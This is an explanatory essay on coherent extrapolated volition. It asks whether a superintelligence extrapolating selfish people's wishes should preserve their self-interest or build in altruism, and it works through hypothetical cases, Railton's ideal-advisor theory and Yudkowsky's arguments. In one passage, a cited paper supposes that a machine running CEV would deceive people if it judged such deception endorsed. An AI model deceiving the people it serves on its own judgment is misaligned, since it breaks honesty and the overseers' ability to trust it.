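# Selfish People and Coherent Extrapolated Volition: Should Extrapolation Preserve Self-Interest or Build In Altruism?

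## What extrapolated volition is, and why a selfish person is a problem for it

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for what goal people should give a superintelligence, an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety theorist, published it in 2004 through the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The machine would work out what humans would want if they knew more, thought more clearly and were closer to the people they wish to be, and it would act where those improved wishes agree. It would not take orders or follow a moral code written by its programmers.

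The proposal rests on the hope that human wishes, once improved in this way, will be decent. But some people care about little besides themselves. If a superintelligence improves such a person's knowledge and reasoning but leaves their concerns unchanged, the result may be an informed, clever and still selfish will with enormous power behind it. This report is about whether designers should accept that result, dilute it or prevent it.

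### Fred and the two boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins the case for extrapolating a person's volition with a simple example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A has done what Fred said without helping him. Fred asked for A only because he thought it held the diamond. He will predictably regret getting A, and he would have been content with B.

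Yudkowsky calls the choice Fred actually makes his "decision" and the sense in which he wants box B his "volition". To find the volition, the helper imagines a Fred who knows where the diamond is and asks what that Fred would choose. With only two boxes, this step is so small that it is easy to miss.

A machine that can rearrange the world does far more damage than a friend when it takes a request too literally, which is why Yudkowsky advises locking away any wish-granting genie that pays attention to people's decisions but ignores their volitions. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, gives a similar motive for CEV, which is that people's current wishes are probably confused, biased, ignorant, inconsistent and self-destructive.

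Harder questions need longer extrapolations. Suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers. He would need years of education before he could say how to write the code of a benevolent AI, and today's Fred might not recognise the person he had become. Yudkowsky calls this gap "distance". At short distance, Fred would readily agree with the extrapolation once somebody explained it. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument before it became obvious in hindsight, and at long distance, his present self would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks a human helping another human should stop at short distance. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his answer, because people extrapolate one another badly and are strongly inclined to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". He thinks different precautions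 apply to a superintelligence, but he still wants long-distance extrapolations to count far more as warnings against doing something than as instructions to do it.

### The formula

Yudkowsky's 2004 essay states the idea of coherent extrapolated volition in one long sentence, which he describes as poetic, and then explains it clause by clause. Our coherent extrapolated volition is what we would wish if we met several conditions, with some limits on how a machine may use the answer.

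- "Knew more" covers missing and mistaken facts, such as the whereabouts of the diamond.
- "Thought faster" covers better reasoning as well as quicker reasoning: someone planning to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, see a simpler way and prefer it.
- "Were more the people we wished we were" gives weight to a person's wishes about his own character, so that a desire he would gladly be rid of counts for less.
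- "Had grown up farther together" places the imagined development in company, since people change by living and arguing with others, and nobody's future resembles that of a man making his decisions alone in a padded cell.
- "Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" confines the machine to matters on which the forecast is reasonably definite; elsewhere it leaves options open.
- "Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere" confines it to matters on which different people's wishes support one another.
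- "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" lets a person's own standards decide which of his desires enter the calculation at all.
- "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" allows the procedure to rewrite or replace itself.

Much of the definition's moral content comes from the clause about the people we wished we were, and Yudkowsky gives it the longest example. Fred has decided to kill a man named Steve. He says that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. An inspection of Fred's mind shows that he hates Steve and made up that reason. It also shows that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes one day to hate nobody, a hope that would deepen as he matured. If the machine extrapolates that growth and lets the hatred shrink, the resulting Fred is horrified by his old plan. Killing Steve is therefore not part of Fred's volition at medium distance.

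The correction comes entirely from what Fred already values and hopes for, with no added rule against murder. The clause would provide less basis for correcting someone who had no similar hope for himself.

Yudkowsky later restated the scheme in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital. The entry lists three core directions for extrapolating an individual's volition: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more understanding of oneself, with some added self-control. It does not list the wish to be a better person as a separate direction. *Aligned to whom?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, an online supplement to the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, again includes that wish, defining the scheme partly by what people would agree on if "they were more the kind of person they wish they were".

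### One person, and everybody

The formula has two steps that an argument about selfishness has to keep separate. The first extrapolates a single person's volition, as when the machine starts from Fred and works out what Fred would want. The second combines many such results into one policy. Volitions can be selfish but combined fairly, or generous but combined unfairly, so a defect in either step needs its own remedy.

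"Coherent" describes how different people's extrapolated volitions are combined, which is not by majority vote. Yudkowsky says that a weak and muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips while disagreeing about the best pizza topping. The machine should act on the shared wish about paperclips and not intervene over pizza toppings.

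The extrapolation base is the set of individuals whose volitions the machine extrapolates. Yudkowsky and Soares would include all living humans. They say this is not an ideal, but defend it as the obvious choice that people who disagree about much else could accept. Animals, and minds that people create later, would be outside the base, so the machine would not extrapolate their volitions even though the result could harm them. *If Anyone Builds It* explains that they would still have some influence through living humans who care about them, or who would care if they knew more. Their protection therefore depends on how much the people in the base care about them, and a base full of egoists would not protect them for their own sake.

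The initial dynamic is the procedure that programmers write first. Yudkowsky intended it to find out what people would want and then give way to whatever they preferred, even if that was not CEV at all. In his words, its purpose is "not to be the solution, but to ask what solution we want". This is also why he began with a collective procedure instead of giving each individual a separate wish. A scheme of separate wishes needs rules about who counts as an individual and how the wishes interact. No single person's volition could later rewrite those rules or make the scheme collective, so any mistake in it would be permanent, whereas a collective procedure could still replace itself with an individual one.

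A theory in moral philosophy has almost the same name. According to LessWrong's page on extrapolated volition, the theory holds that when a person says "right", the word refers to the result of extrapolating that person's own way of deciding. The reference stays fixed to the mind he actually has, so if a pill made him want to kill people, that would not make killing right. The page places the theory near the reflective equilibrium of John Rawls and Nelson Goodman, in which a person adjusts principles and particular judgments until they fit, and the accounts of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton, in which the good is what an ideally informed adviser would recommend.

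CEV as a plan for a machine does not depend on this theory. Someone could reject the theory and still favour CEV as a fair settlement among people who disagree. In 2004 Yudkowsky described implementing it as "just my attempt not to be a jerk", and he denied that its output would have moral authority. It is also possible to accept the theory but oppose running the world according to strangers' extrapolated wishes. So proving that a man's volition is selfish would not settle whether a machine should act on it.

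The plan has also always depended on being able to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. The 2004 essay describes what its author wanted a superintelligence to do and leaves aside how to make it do that. Arbital presents CEV as the ideal for builders who are already extremely confident that they can align a machine with complicated goals. It recommends that a first project instead build something that carries out limited tasks, and suggests that everyone might agree to try CEV with the second. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and call the whole topic mostly a distraction at present, because they think nobody can yet get any particular goal into an AI.

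### Egoism, altruism and spite

"Selfish" has several ordinary meanings, and the argument about CEV changes with each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* defines altruistic behaviour as behaviour motivated by a desire to benefit someone else for that person's sake. Such behaviour need not involve sacrifice. A man who is too ill to use his theatre ticket and rings the box office so that somebody else can have the seat acts altruistically and loses nothing. Altruistic behaviour can also have other motives. A driver who slows down near children may do it both for their sake and to avoid legal trouble.

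Self-interest is concern for one's own life and welfare. Nearly everyone has it, mostly alongside concern for others, and it is not a defect that extrapolation should correct. Fred's wish for the diamond, for example, was self-interested. An egoist is someone whose only ultimate concern is his own good. He may help people often and reliably, but always as a means to that end. Spite, which the encyclopedia calls malice, is the desire to harm others for its own sake. A spiteful person will give up something of his own to see his neighbour suffer. An egoist will not, but he also won't give up anything to prevent the suffering unless he gets something back.

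The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) distinguishes three claims that philosophers call "egoism". Psychological egoism is the claim that each person has only one ultimate aim, their own welfare. Ethical egoism is the claim that an action is morally required of a person exactly when, and because, it best serves that person's interest. Rational egoism is the same claim about what a person ought to do, without restricting the "ought" to morality.

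The problem for CEV requires none of these, only that some people's considered values are selfish. Psychological egoism is probably false. The psychologist Daniel Batson found that people who felt strong empathy for someone in distress still helped even when they could easily stop watching, and even when they believed nobody would know if they refused. The philosopher Gregory Kavka offered a weaker and more plausible thesis, "predominant egoism": people act unselfishly only rarely, and then mostly when the sacrifice is small and the gain to others large, or when the beneficiaries are friends, family or favourite causes. But evidence that many people have some altruism does not show that everyone does, or that altruism would prevail in everyone who thought long enough.

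### Victor

Victor is a hypothetical selfish man. He is intelligent and even-tempered, and he ultimately cares only about how his own life goes. He keeps his promises because people who break them lose business. The misery of strangers neither pleases nor saddens him. He knows this about himself and does not wish to be different.

Suppose a superintelligence sets out to serve Victor's extrapolated volition. He asks for a drug that he believes will lengthen his life. The drug is poison, so the machine gives him a treatment that works. So far, his mistake is like Fred's choice of the wrong box. Next he asks for a household of artificial servants, conscious minds running on computers, who would be miserable doing the work. He assumes that they feel nothing, so the machine shows him evidence that they would suffer. Victor examines the evidence, accepts it, and still wants the servants.

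The truth about the drug changed what Victor wanted because he already wanted to live, but the truth about the servants bears on nothing he cares about. Extrapolation left Fred still wanting his diamond, which most people would call respectful, and the same restraint leaves Victor indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds it implausible, and objectionably paternalistic, to say that a man has mistaken his own interest and that his real welfare lies in kindness, when his preferences all favour ignoring the plight of others and do not rest on false beliefs.

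Yudkowsky anticipated this worry. He replied that anyone who fears human beings are rotten must be comparing them with something nicer, and that a human mind imagined that nicer thing. Extrapolation is supposed to draw on the part of a person that recoils from bad outcomes. This is a good answer for people who recoil, but Victor looked at the servants and did not. In his case, the answer helps only if further reflection would change him or if other people's volitions restrain him, and Yudkowsky conceded that a selfish majority was "a real possibility".

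CEV has no other standard by which to judge Victor's answer wrong. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of fixed constraints on AI, calls CEV "volitional all the way down", because the test of correctness is still what humanity would want. In the paper's example, a machine running CEV would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humanity endorsed some benevolent deception.

Designers who expect someone like Victor have three options. They can keep his selfishness, extrapolating him faithfully without adding values of their own and having the machine serve the extrapolated Victor. They can keep it but combine people's wishes impartially, so that his count no more than anyone else's. Or they can build in altruism from the start, with a rule, a filter or an initial push that makes the result altruistic whatever Victor is like. In 2004, Yudkowsky listed a version of the third option as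 a fallback in case plain extrapolation of humanity turned out badly. It would start instead from an idealised generic human being with "an initial push toward altruism".

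## What each step of extrapolation does to a selfish person

How often designers would face that choice depends on how many selfish people would remain selfish after extrapolation. The Victor who wanted artificial servants is only one kind of selfish man, and three other men could make the same request of the machine.

Mistaken Victor wants the servants because he thinks they feel nothing, and he believes that strangers suffer less than people claim. He would mind if he learned otherwise. Reluctant Victor knows the servants would be miserable and wants them anyway, but he is ashamed of this and wishes he were someone who could not enjoy such a household. Contented Victor is the man already described. He knows they would be miserable, does not care, and does not wish to be different. Spiteful Victor wants the servants to be miserable and would pay extra for it.

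The machine cannot tell these men apart by what they ask for. The clauses of Yudkowsky's formula affect them very differently.

| Clause | Mistaken | Reluctant | Contented | Spiteful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew more | Drops the request | Learns little that he did not know | Serves himself better | Drops any grudge that rests on a false belief |
| Thought faster | Sees what else follows from the servants' suffering | Finds ways to become kinder | Makes better plans | May decide that revenge costs too much |
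| Were more the people we wished we were | Changes little | Loses much of his selfishness | Does not change | Changes only if he dislikes his own spite |
| Had grown up farther together | Probably becomes kinder | Probably becomes kinder | Unclear | Unclear |
| Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated | Changes little | Leaves his selfish desires out | Keeps them in | Keeps the spite in, unless it shames him |

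### More knowledge and better reasoning

Mistaken Victor is like Fred choosing the wrong box. He already had some concern for others, but a false belief kept him from acting on it. He may resist the evidence. Yudkowsky imagines a Fred who refuses to discuss the possibility that the diamond is in box B, yet would be indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls such a volition "muddled", meaning that it contradicts itself. Victor is muddled in the same way if he won't read the research on artificial minds but would be sick with remorse if somebody made him read it, so his refusal isn't evidence of a settled wish for the servants.

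Contented Victor has no dormant concern for others that more evidence could bring out. He is much like the "sensible knave" that Peter Railton borrows from David Hume in *Moral Realism* (1986), a man who breaks his word, cheats or steals whenever it suits him. The knave understands justice perfectly well. He can tell just institutions from those that merely look just, and he uses the difference in his schemes. He knows that for most people being just is a source of much that makes life worthwhile. He admits that his own attitude is unjust, and adds, "But what is that to me?"

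Railton thinks Knave can say this without failing to understand anything. This view depends on an instrumental view of reason, in which a person's reasons for acting come from his own ends. Philosophers who hold that reason itself demands concern for others would say Victor has made a mistake that better thinking would expose. If Railton is right, teaching Victor ethics only gives him more facts to use in his plans.

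The result also depends heavily on how the machine adds the knowledge. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong article by Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88, describes one possible method. The machine builds a model that predicts a person's decisions, separates the person's ultimate values from their beliefs about the world, replaces those beliefs with its own, and runs the model again. A man who reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water, gets water. This method leaves contented Victor's values alone because the machine changes only his beliefs.

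Yudkowsky's 2004 essay describes a looser process. The machine estimates what would happen to a mind given new knowledge, a year to think, or fifty years of growing up. Those years could change a man's values as well as his plans. Railton allows for such changes, saying that when a new belief alters a desire, the adjustment may be "merely psychological", with no rule of logic behind it. Vivid knowledge of what the servants feel might awaken sympathy in a man who had never felt any, or it might leave him as he was. The result depends on his psychology, so the clause alone does not determine it. Contented Victor is defined as someone whom such knowledge would not change. Arbital discusses such people under the "selfish bastards" problem, which supposes that most of humanity would stay selfish under any reasonable extrapolation, and not just because the programmers had picked a broken one.

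Faster thought makes contented Victor more prudent. He may notice that being generous to neighbours who can return the favour benefits him more than he had thought. He has no such reason to be generous to servants who cannot leave or retaliate.

Knowledge and argument sometimes overcome spite. In one of Arbital's examples, a man wants revenge on the Capulet family until someone explains what revenge does to civilisations in the long run. In another, a man campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes his motives are good. He changes his mind when a printout of his emotions shows that he is bitter towards people who wear green shoes. But these changes of mind depend on the avenger caring about civilisation and the campaigner caring whether his motives are good. Spiteful Victor already knows that he is bitter and doesn't mind, so he would learn nothing new from the printout. Better information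 would mostly help him hurt people more efficiently.

### Fred and Steve

The clause about "the people we wished we were" can change what a person wants in ways that knowledge and reasoning cannot, as Yudkowsky's case of Fred and Steve shows. In the first version, Fred consciously believes that murder is wrong and has only a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve. Killing Steve on Fred's behalf would not help Fred. In the harder version, Fred has decided to murder Steve and claims to be protecting Steve's victims, but he is acting from a hatred that he hopes to outgrow.

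Fred hopes to be free of hatred by growing into a celestial being of pure energy. Such beings are a myth of his people, but the machine predicts that he will still want to be free of hatred after he stops believing in them.

With his hatred reduced, Fred would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky suspects that if people routinely edited their own minds, they would see this regret as much like regret over choosing the wrong box.

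Fred's horror proves little by itself. Almost any man who planned a murder out of hatred would be appalled by the plan once the hatred was gone, and a man who spared an enemy out of pity might be appalled by his own weakness once the pity was gone. A machine that was free to choose which emotion to reduce could therefore lead people to condemn either murder or mercy. It is entitled to reduce Fred's hatred because Fred himself hopes to lose it.

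Suppose Fred has no such hope. He comes from a family that honours feuds, and he thinks a man who stops hating his enemies has lost his self-respect. The machine can still show him that he made up the story about Steve's victims, but he then admits that he hates Steve and considers that reason enough to kill him. He sometimes feels sorry for Steve and is ashamed of it. In his case, the clause makes matters worse, because the man he wishes he were would go through with the murder.

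Yudkowsky would refuse to kill Steve whatever Fred wanted, because he has ethics of his own. He raises the case only to ask whether killing Steve would be helping Fred. Later in the essay he says he thinks it proper for a CEV, too, to decline some things that people coherently want. With the feuding Fred, the refusal has to come from somewhere other than Fred, perhaps from Steve's volition and everyone else's, or from a rule written by the designers.

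### The man who wishes he were better

Reluctant Victor is close to the original Fred, and the clause affects him most. It treats his selfishness as he does, as a habit he would drop if he could. But the kinder Victor may be far from the present one, and Yudkowsky makes distance weaken instructions faster than warnings. The machine would therefore take into account the kinder Victor's objection to the household of servants, but it would be slower to give away the present Victor's fortune on the kinder Victor's authority.

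Reluctant Victor may also carry less weight than he deserves when the machine combines people's wishes. In Yudkowsky's account, agreement counts for more when people support their wishes with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy, and opposition counts for less when it is muddled. Reluctant Victor is muddled because he wants the servants and wants not to want them, while contented Victor has a settled philosophy. Unless extrapolation resolves reluctant Victor's conflict, his uneasy conscience could count for less than contented Victor's indifference. Yudkowsky had a different doubt about putting these weighting rules into the initial dynamic. He feared they would make the programmers' first design too hard to replace.

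### Whether the clauses are neutral

Two of the clauses look likely to favour altruism, as Yudkowsky plainly hoped, even though faithful extrapolation is supposed to add none of the designers' own values. He distinguishes "human", what we are, from "humane", what we, being human, wish we were, and he wants the extrapolation to capture both. He imagines people growing up together partly for accuracy and partly so that the forecast can include "memetic and social forces contributing to niceness" ("memetic" refers to ideas spreading from person to person). He adds that the process may judge some social influences not worth extrapolating, such as the most appealing trash-talk television, which a merely accurate forecast of Victor's social life would include.

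A critic could say that this builds in altruism indirectly. Yudkowsky answers this objection when discussing a cruder scheme, which would extrapolate compassion and leave out hatred. He argues that the idea that compassion is better came from a human judgement, and he would rather extrapolate that judgement than have programmers choose the emotions. The clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" applies the same principle to every desire.

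Even wisdom is defined by the person being extrapolated. The extrapolation works out what he would count as wise if he knew more and thought faster, then what the resulting wiser person would count as wise, and so on. It has to climb "from the foothills of your current self", so if contented Victor thinks wisdom means looking after himself without illusions, the extrapolation moves him in that direction.

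This is a good defence of the clause about the people we wished we were. The clause strengthens whatever traits a person admires, so a trader who despises himself for flinching when he ruins a rival would become more ruthless. If it makes humanity kinder overall, that is because more people wish to be kind than ruthless. Yudkowsky believes that the wish to be better is culturally universal, though he calls his intuitive grounds for this "worthless reasoning".

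The clause does favor a man's wishes about his own character over his everyday appetites, even when the appetites are stronger. Arbital acknowledges that greater self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. A designer who weighed desires only by their strength might give reluctant Victor his servants.

The defence is weaker for the clause about growing up together. Contented Victor never asked for company that would soften him. If he foresaw that fifty years among kind people would make him kind, he could object to those years as Fred would object to a pill that made him want to kill. The softened Victor would be glad of the change, but a man hardened by fifty years among thugs might be just as glad of his, so approval after the event does not show that an influence was legitimate. It therefore matters whether the machine consults Victor before or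 after the influence has changed him. If it consults him before, he can refuse the influence, and the clause no longer favours altruism in his case.

Other people's influence can also make someone more selfish. Yudkowsky worries that a selfish 80 per cent of humanity might ensure that the other 20 per cent grew up selfish too.

The rule for combining wishes also tends to favor love over hatred. Yudkowsky points out that the hatreds of Israelis and Palestinians, or of Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, oppose each other. Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes add up. Spiteful Victor would lose much of his influence if his enemies hated him back, because their hatred would cancel his. He would keep it if nearly everyone shared his hatred of the same small group, or if his victims were outside the extrapolation base. Contented Victor hates nobody, so he would lose no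 influence this way.

### What the ideal Victor wants, and for whom

"What would Victor want if he were fully informed?" can mean what the informed Victor would want for himself, or what he would want for the actual Victor, who is still uninformed. Crazy88 and Muehlhauser illustrate the difference with a man who wants to see a film. He should look up when it starts, but his fully informed counterpart has no desire to, because he already knows. If the man adopted his counterpart's desires, he wouldn't look it up either.

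Philosophers call this kind of problem the conditional fallacy, which occurs when someone tries to learn about a thing by imagining it under some condition, but the condition changes the thing. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a post on a philosophy blog, presents Railton's theory of a person's good as an attempt to avoid this fallacy.

Railton calls the actual person A, and calls the same person A+ when he has full knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and no defect in reasoning about means and ends. In Railton's theory, A's good is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances, rather than what A+ wants for himself. Such accounts are called ideal-advisor theories because the improved person advises the ordinary one.

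Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller abroad who feels wretched and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of him, can see that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk, which is hard to digest, would make him worse. He also knows that Lonnie would find clear liquids distasteful, but he would still want to drink them if he were in Lonnie's place. Clear liquids are therefore good for Lonnie, whatever Lonnie-Plus might like to drink himself.

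For many unselfish desires, it makes little difference whether the machine asks Fred-Plus what he wants as himself or what he would want in Fred's place. If Fred wants fewer children to go hungry, Fred-Plus can want the same thing for the same children either way. But a selfish desire is about whoever has it. Contented Victor wants his own life to go well, so if Victor-Plus has inherited that concern and no other, he wants Victor-Plus's life to go well. Asked what he wants, he might tell the machine to keep him in existence and give him everything. He would care about the actual Victor no more than about a stranger, unless he regarded the two as one person, which depends on what "me" refers to.

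So a machine could extrapolate an egoist faithfully and produce an adviser who is indifferent to the person he advises. Railton's wording avoids this by requiring Victor-Plus to choose as though he were going to live Victor's life, so his selfishness makes him choose well for Victor.

It may be hard to hold him to that supposition. Railton concedes that A+ may find it psychologically impossible to set aside the desires he has in his own circumstances, and compares this to a measurement that disturbs what it measures. The philosopher David Sobel raised a more alarming possibility, discussed by crazy88 and Muehlhauser, that a person used to an ideal existence might judge his ordinary self to be better off dead. Someone might judge his own life the same way after an accident that caused severe mental damage. An adviser who cared about others might hesitate to act on such a judgement, but Victor-Plus,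 once he was thinking only of himself, would have no concern for the actual Victor to make him hesitate.

A reader's comment under Arbital's entry suggests giving the improved self only the knowledge and skills that the actual person could acquire with enough time and resources. The improved self would then see the actual person as misinformed but able to improve, instead of as hopeless. This might protect Victor from his adviser, but it would not protect the servants.

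Railton's theory was never meant to protect them. *Facts and values* (1986, reprinted 2003) deals with non-moral goodness, or what someone's good consists in, and sets moral value aside. In *Moral Realism*, Railton accepts that some people may be so constituted that they need "not-very-appetizing things" to flourish. He would rather call a cruel desire morally bad than deny that satisfying it could be good for someone. Victor-Plus could therefore give Victor sound advice about his own good and still tell him to keep the servants. The theory leaves open the moral question of whether anyone should provide them.

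## The case for preserving self-interest

After extrapolation, Contented Victor has more knowledge and better plans, but he still wants his household of suffering servants. A designer who foresaw this could add a rule requiring the machine to give weight to everyone's welfare. Yudkowsky refused to add such a rule in 2004, although he admitted that CEV could in theory do "arbitrarily awful things". He refused because he doubted that designers knew enough to improve on what people would want or had any right to try, not because he admired selfishness.

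### Where the preference for compassion comes from

Yudkowsky rejected extrapolating compassion alone because the preference for compassion is itself a human judgement, which extrapolation will pick up wherever people hold it. Programmers who add it by hand are therefore guessing at a result that extrapolation would reach anyway, using more knowledge than they have.

He treats every moral claim this way. If there is an argument for altruism that no open-minded person could resist, the extrapolated people will accept it and write an altruistic successor to the initial dynamic. He doubts that there is such an argument, but says he allowed for one. A designer who wants to build altruism in doesn't need to if extrapolated people would accept the reasons for it. If they would reject those reasons after hearing everything in their favour, the designer has to explain why he is imposing altruism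 anyway.

That is a good reply to a designer who thinks everybody agrees with him deep down, but it fails for contented Victor, who has no wish to be better. At most, it shows that humanity as a whole contains a preference for compassion, which may not prevail once the machine combines everyone's wishes. The designer can also simply explain that the servants would suffer, and that he cares about that even if Victor doesn't.

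A judgement isn't reliable just because human beings make it, since they also produce hatred. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss the argument that natural selection shaped some human values in a way that gives us reason to distrust them. For example, people might favour their own group only because ancestors who did so left more descendants. Dale and Saad think humanity's moral record suggests that aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one.

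A defender of faithful extrapolation can reply that extrapolated people would also know about natural selection, and could discount any value discredited by its evolutionary origin. But they would do so only if they cared where their values came from. Victor might learn that he looks after himself because it helped his ancestors breed, and be glad that it did. The same doubts apply to compassion, which natural selection also shaped, so they do little to support building it in.

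### Rules that their authors get wrong

Even a designer who is right to want altruism has to write it down correctly. Yudkowsky illustrates the difficulty with a simplified picture of human motivation as a sum of many drives:

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

Here x is a possible outcome, and each term measures how well it satisfies one drive. He says human minds don't work like this, but this simplification helps distinguish two kinds of mistake. Suppose the designers pick the ten drives they think matter most and give the machine rough copies, V₁ to V₁₀. The copies will differ from the originals, and the machine will ignore the other 235 drives. He mentions the science-fiction story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from pain and distress but disregard their liberty.

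Designers who build in altruism must still decide what it requires. The rule "care about everyone's welfare" does not specify whether welfare means pleasure or getting what one wants, whether it matters that people run their own lives, or whether a mother may put her own child first. A generous designer with a mistaken idea of welfare would impose the mistake on everybody. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build a superintelligence and program in their own values, including glorious death in combat. Altruism would not have prevented this mistake, because an altruist who valued such a death would have wanted it for other people too.

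The rule might also exclude values wiser than its author's. Yudkowsky notes how recently black Americans had to sit at the back of the bus, and suspects that our descendants will be equally appalled by something we consider harmless. Extrapolation is meant to identify it. He asks designers to imagine learning that plain CEV would have produced a kinder humankind, and that they had spoiled it "using lesser intelligence and lesser niceness". He also warns that it is harder to remove a feature later than to add one. Extrapolated humanity can still adopt altruism if it is a good idea, but may be unable to remove a bad version that was built in.

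This is a strong argument for keeping the first design simple. But CEV's clauses, including the one about growing up together, are also a designer's guesses, and Yudkowsky defends them on the grounds that the initial dynamic can rewrite itself. The extrapolated people decide on that rewriting. If most of them are like contented Victor, they will see no mistake to correct, so leaving altruism out could be as permanent as building it in.

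The argument is also stronger against rules that affect more of life. An order to maximise everyone's welfare would affect every part of life, so an error in it could ruin everything. A ban on creating minds in order to make them suffer would affect much less. Yudkowsky similarly says that CEV should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Even the ban would need careful wording. Every child suffers at some point, so if the designers banned creating any mind that would suffer, the machine might forbid people to have children.

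### Taking over the world by proxy

Yudkowsky would object to building in altruism even if the designers were sure they had the wording right, because he thinks programmers are "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anybody else. When a correspondent, Samantha Atkins, suggested that the vision of a rare individual might be a better goal than the collective one, he answered that programmers who define wisdom and kindness for themselves, and have the machine look for leaders who fit the definition, are "taking over the world by proxy", since they have decided who will rule. On this view, designers who decide in advance what the machine must care about are doing much the same.

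He tests the principle with a question people had asked him about what would happen if programmers from al-Qaeda, the terrorist organisation behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, wrote a superintelligence. He supposes that they are brilliant enough to solve the technical problems and cautious enough to fear their own mistakes, but still want to destroy Israel and the United States and to subordinate women to men. In his scenario, they think of themselves as good people and are afraid of ruining the future of Islam.

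One of them proposes a thought experiment in which an atheistic American Jew is writing a superintelligence, and asks what they could tell him that would stop him from ruining the future. A colleague suggests telling him to follow the Qur'an, but he would never take that advice. They need advice general enough to correct errors he doesn't know he is making, and the best way to persuade him to accept it is to point out that he would want them to follow it too.

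Yudkowsky then puts himself in the American's position. He thinks the terrorists would tell him not to trust his present self, and to extrapolate an Eliezer who knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther with the rest of humanity. They would like him to extrapolate only Muslims, but they know he would refuse, so they would ask him to include the whole world. He would ask the same of them, so he follows the advice himself. A designer tempted to build altruism into the machine can apply the same test by imagining the terrorists building in their own idea of decency, which he would want them to leave out.

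One objection is that the advice suits the terrorists because their values are terrible, and a designer with better values may not need it. The defender replies that the terrorists are as certain of their values as the designer is of his, so his certainty does not entitle him to an exception. He would need other evidence that his values are better, and it would have to persuade people who do not already share them.

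The test may also not rule out every kind of built-in altruism. Each side could advise the other to make the machine care about people unlike its makers, since the American would want it to care about Americans and the terrorists would want it to care about Muslims. But they would disagree about what caring involves, because a terrorist might think that converting an unbeliever was the kindest thing he could do for him. Both sides would therefore accept the rule only while it was too vague to program.

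Another difficulty with the usurpation argument is its assumption that choosing a value seizes power but choosing a procedure does not. Yudkowsky concedes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and that the programmers' choices will make huge differences. He replies that they won't know whom those differences favour. He jokes that one random number fed into the program might make somebody ruler of Australia, but nobody knows which number, so there is no point in fighting over it. This defence does not cover a designer who builds in altruism, because he knows what he is choosing.

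Organising an election affects who wins, but it is not the same as stuffing the ballot box. Still, an organiser who knows that some people have no vote, and that the voters may decide to enslave them, shares the blame if it happens. Victor's servants are like the people without a vote. The programmers are like the organiser, because they chose an extrapolation base of living humans and can foresee what a selfish base might do to minds outside it.

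### The exchange about inalienable rights

Another correspondent, Christian Rovner, was troubled that CEV did not rule out the coercion of minorities. In the fourth of the essay's "Previously Asked Questions", Yudkowsky replies that Rovner is uncomfortable because he believes some things are wrong regardless of what anyone thinks. But Yudkowsky argues that a machine cannot find a list of inalienable rights in the world. It has to get them from the people who believe in them, and if most of extrapolated humanity does not, the majority might win.

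Rovner does not think this follows. Yudkowsky asks whether Rovner would want to be subject to a small minority's idea of an inalienable right if he did not share it. Rovner says he would give them power only over themselves. Yudkowsky answers that this already settles, permanently, how individuals relate to one another. When Rovner says that libertarians do not impose their will on others, Yudkowsky asks him to go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind.

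Yudkowsky admits that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a procedure that permits coercion. He expects humanity to write a bill of rights, perhaps a permanent one, into whatever replaces the initial dynamic. He also expects people to complain afterwards that he should never have put those rights to a vote. But he won't write them himself, because he thinks he would get at least three out of ten wrong.

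Rovner's doubt was reasonable. The machine has to learn about rights from somebody, but that need not be a majority. The programmers could have it ask Rovner instead. Yudkowsky objects that this would be taking over the world, so his answer on rights depends on the usurpation argument and has the same weakness about outsiders.

A right can also protect people without making anyone altruistic. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* suggests that the machine should count a preference about Steve only if it amounts to concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of counting it. The Fred who comes from a feuding family could then go on hating Steve, but his hatred would not influence the machine. The rule would not help Victor's servants, though, because it protects only people in the extrapolation base. Somebody would also have to define "concern for well-being",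 and the terrorist who wants to convert Steve may sincerely want what is good for him.

### Stopping without steering

Yudkowsky lets the programmers prevent a bad outcome only by refusing to go ahead. He writes, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He reasons that programmers, as private individuals, may always decline to take part. The team can shut the machine down until it is irrevocably running, and he thinks doing so would leave humanity no worse off than before.

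The team might give this decision to a Last Judge, a person who inspects the predicted outcome and may only approve or stop it. Yudkowsky suggests choosing someone tolerant and broad-minded. If the prediction showed a world full of households like Victor's, the judge could reject that world entirely, but could not free the servants and keep the rest.

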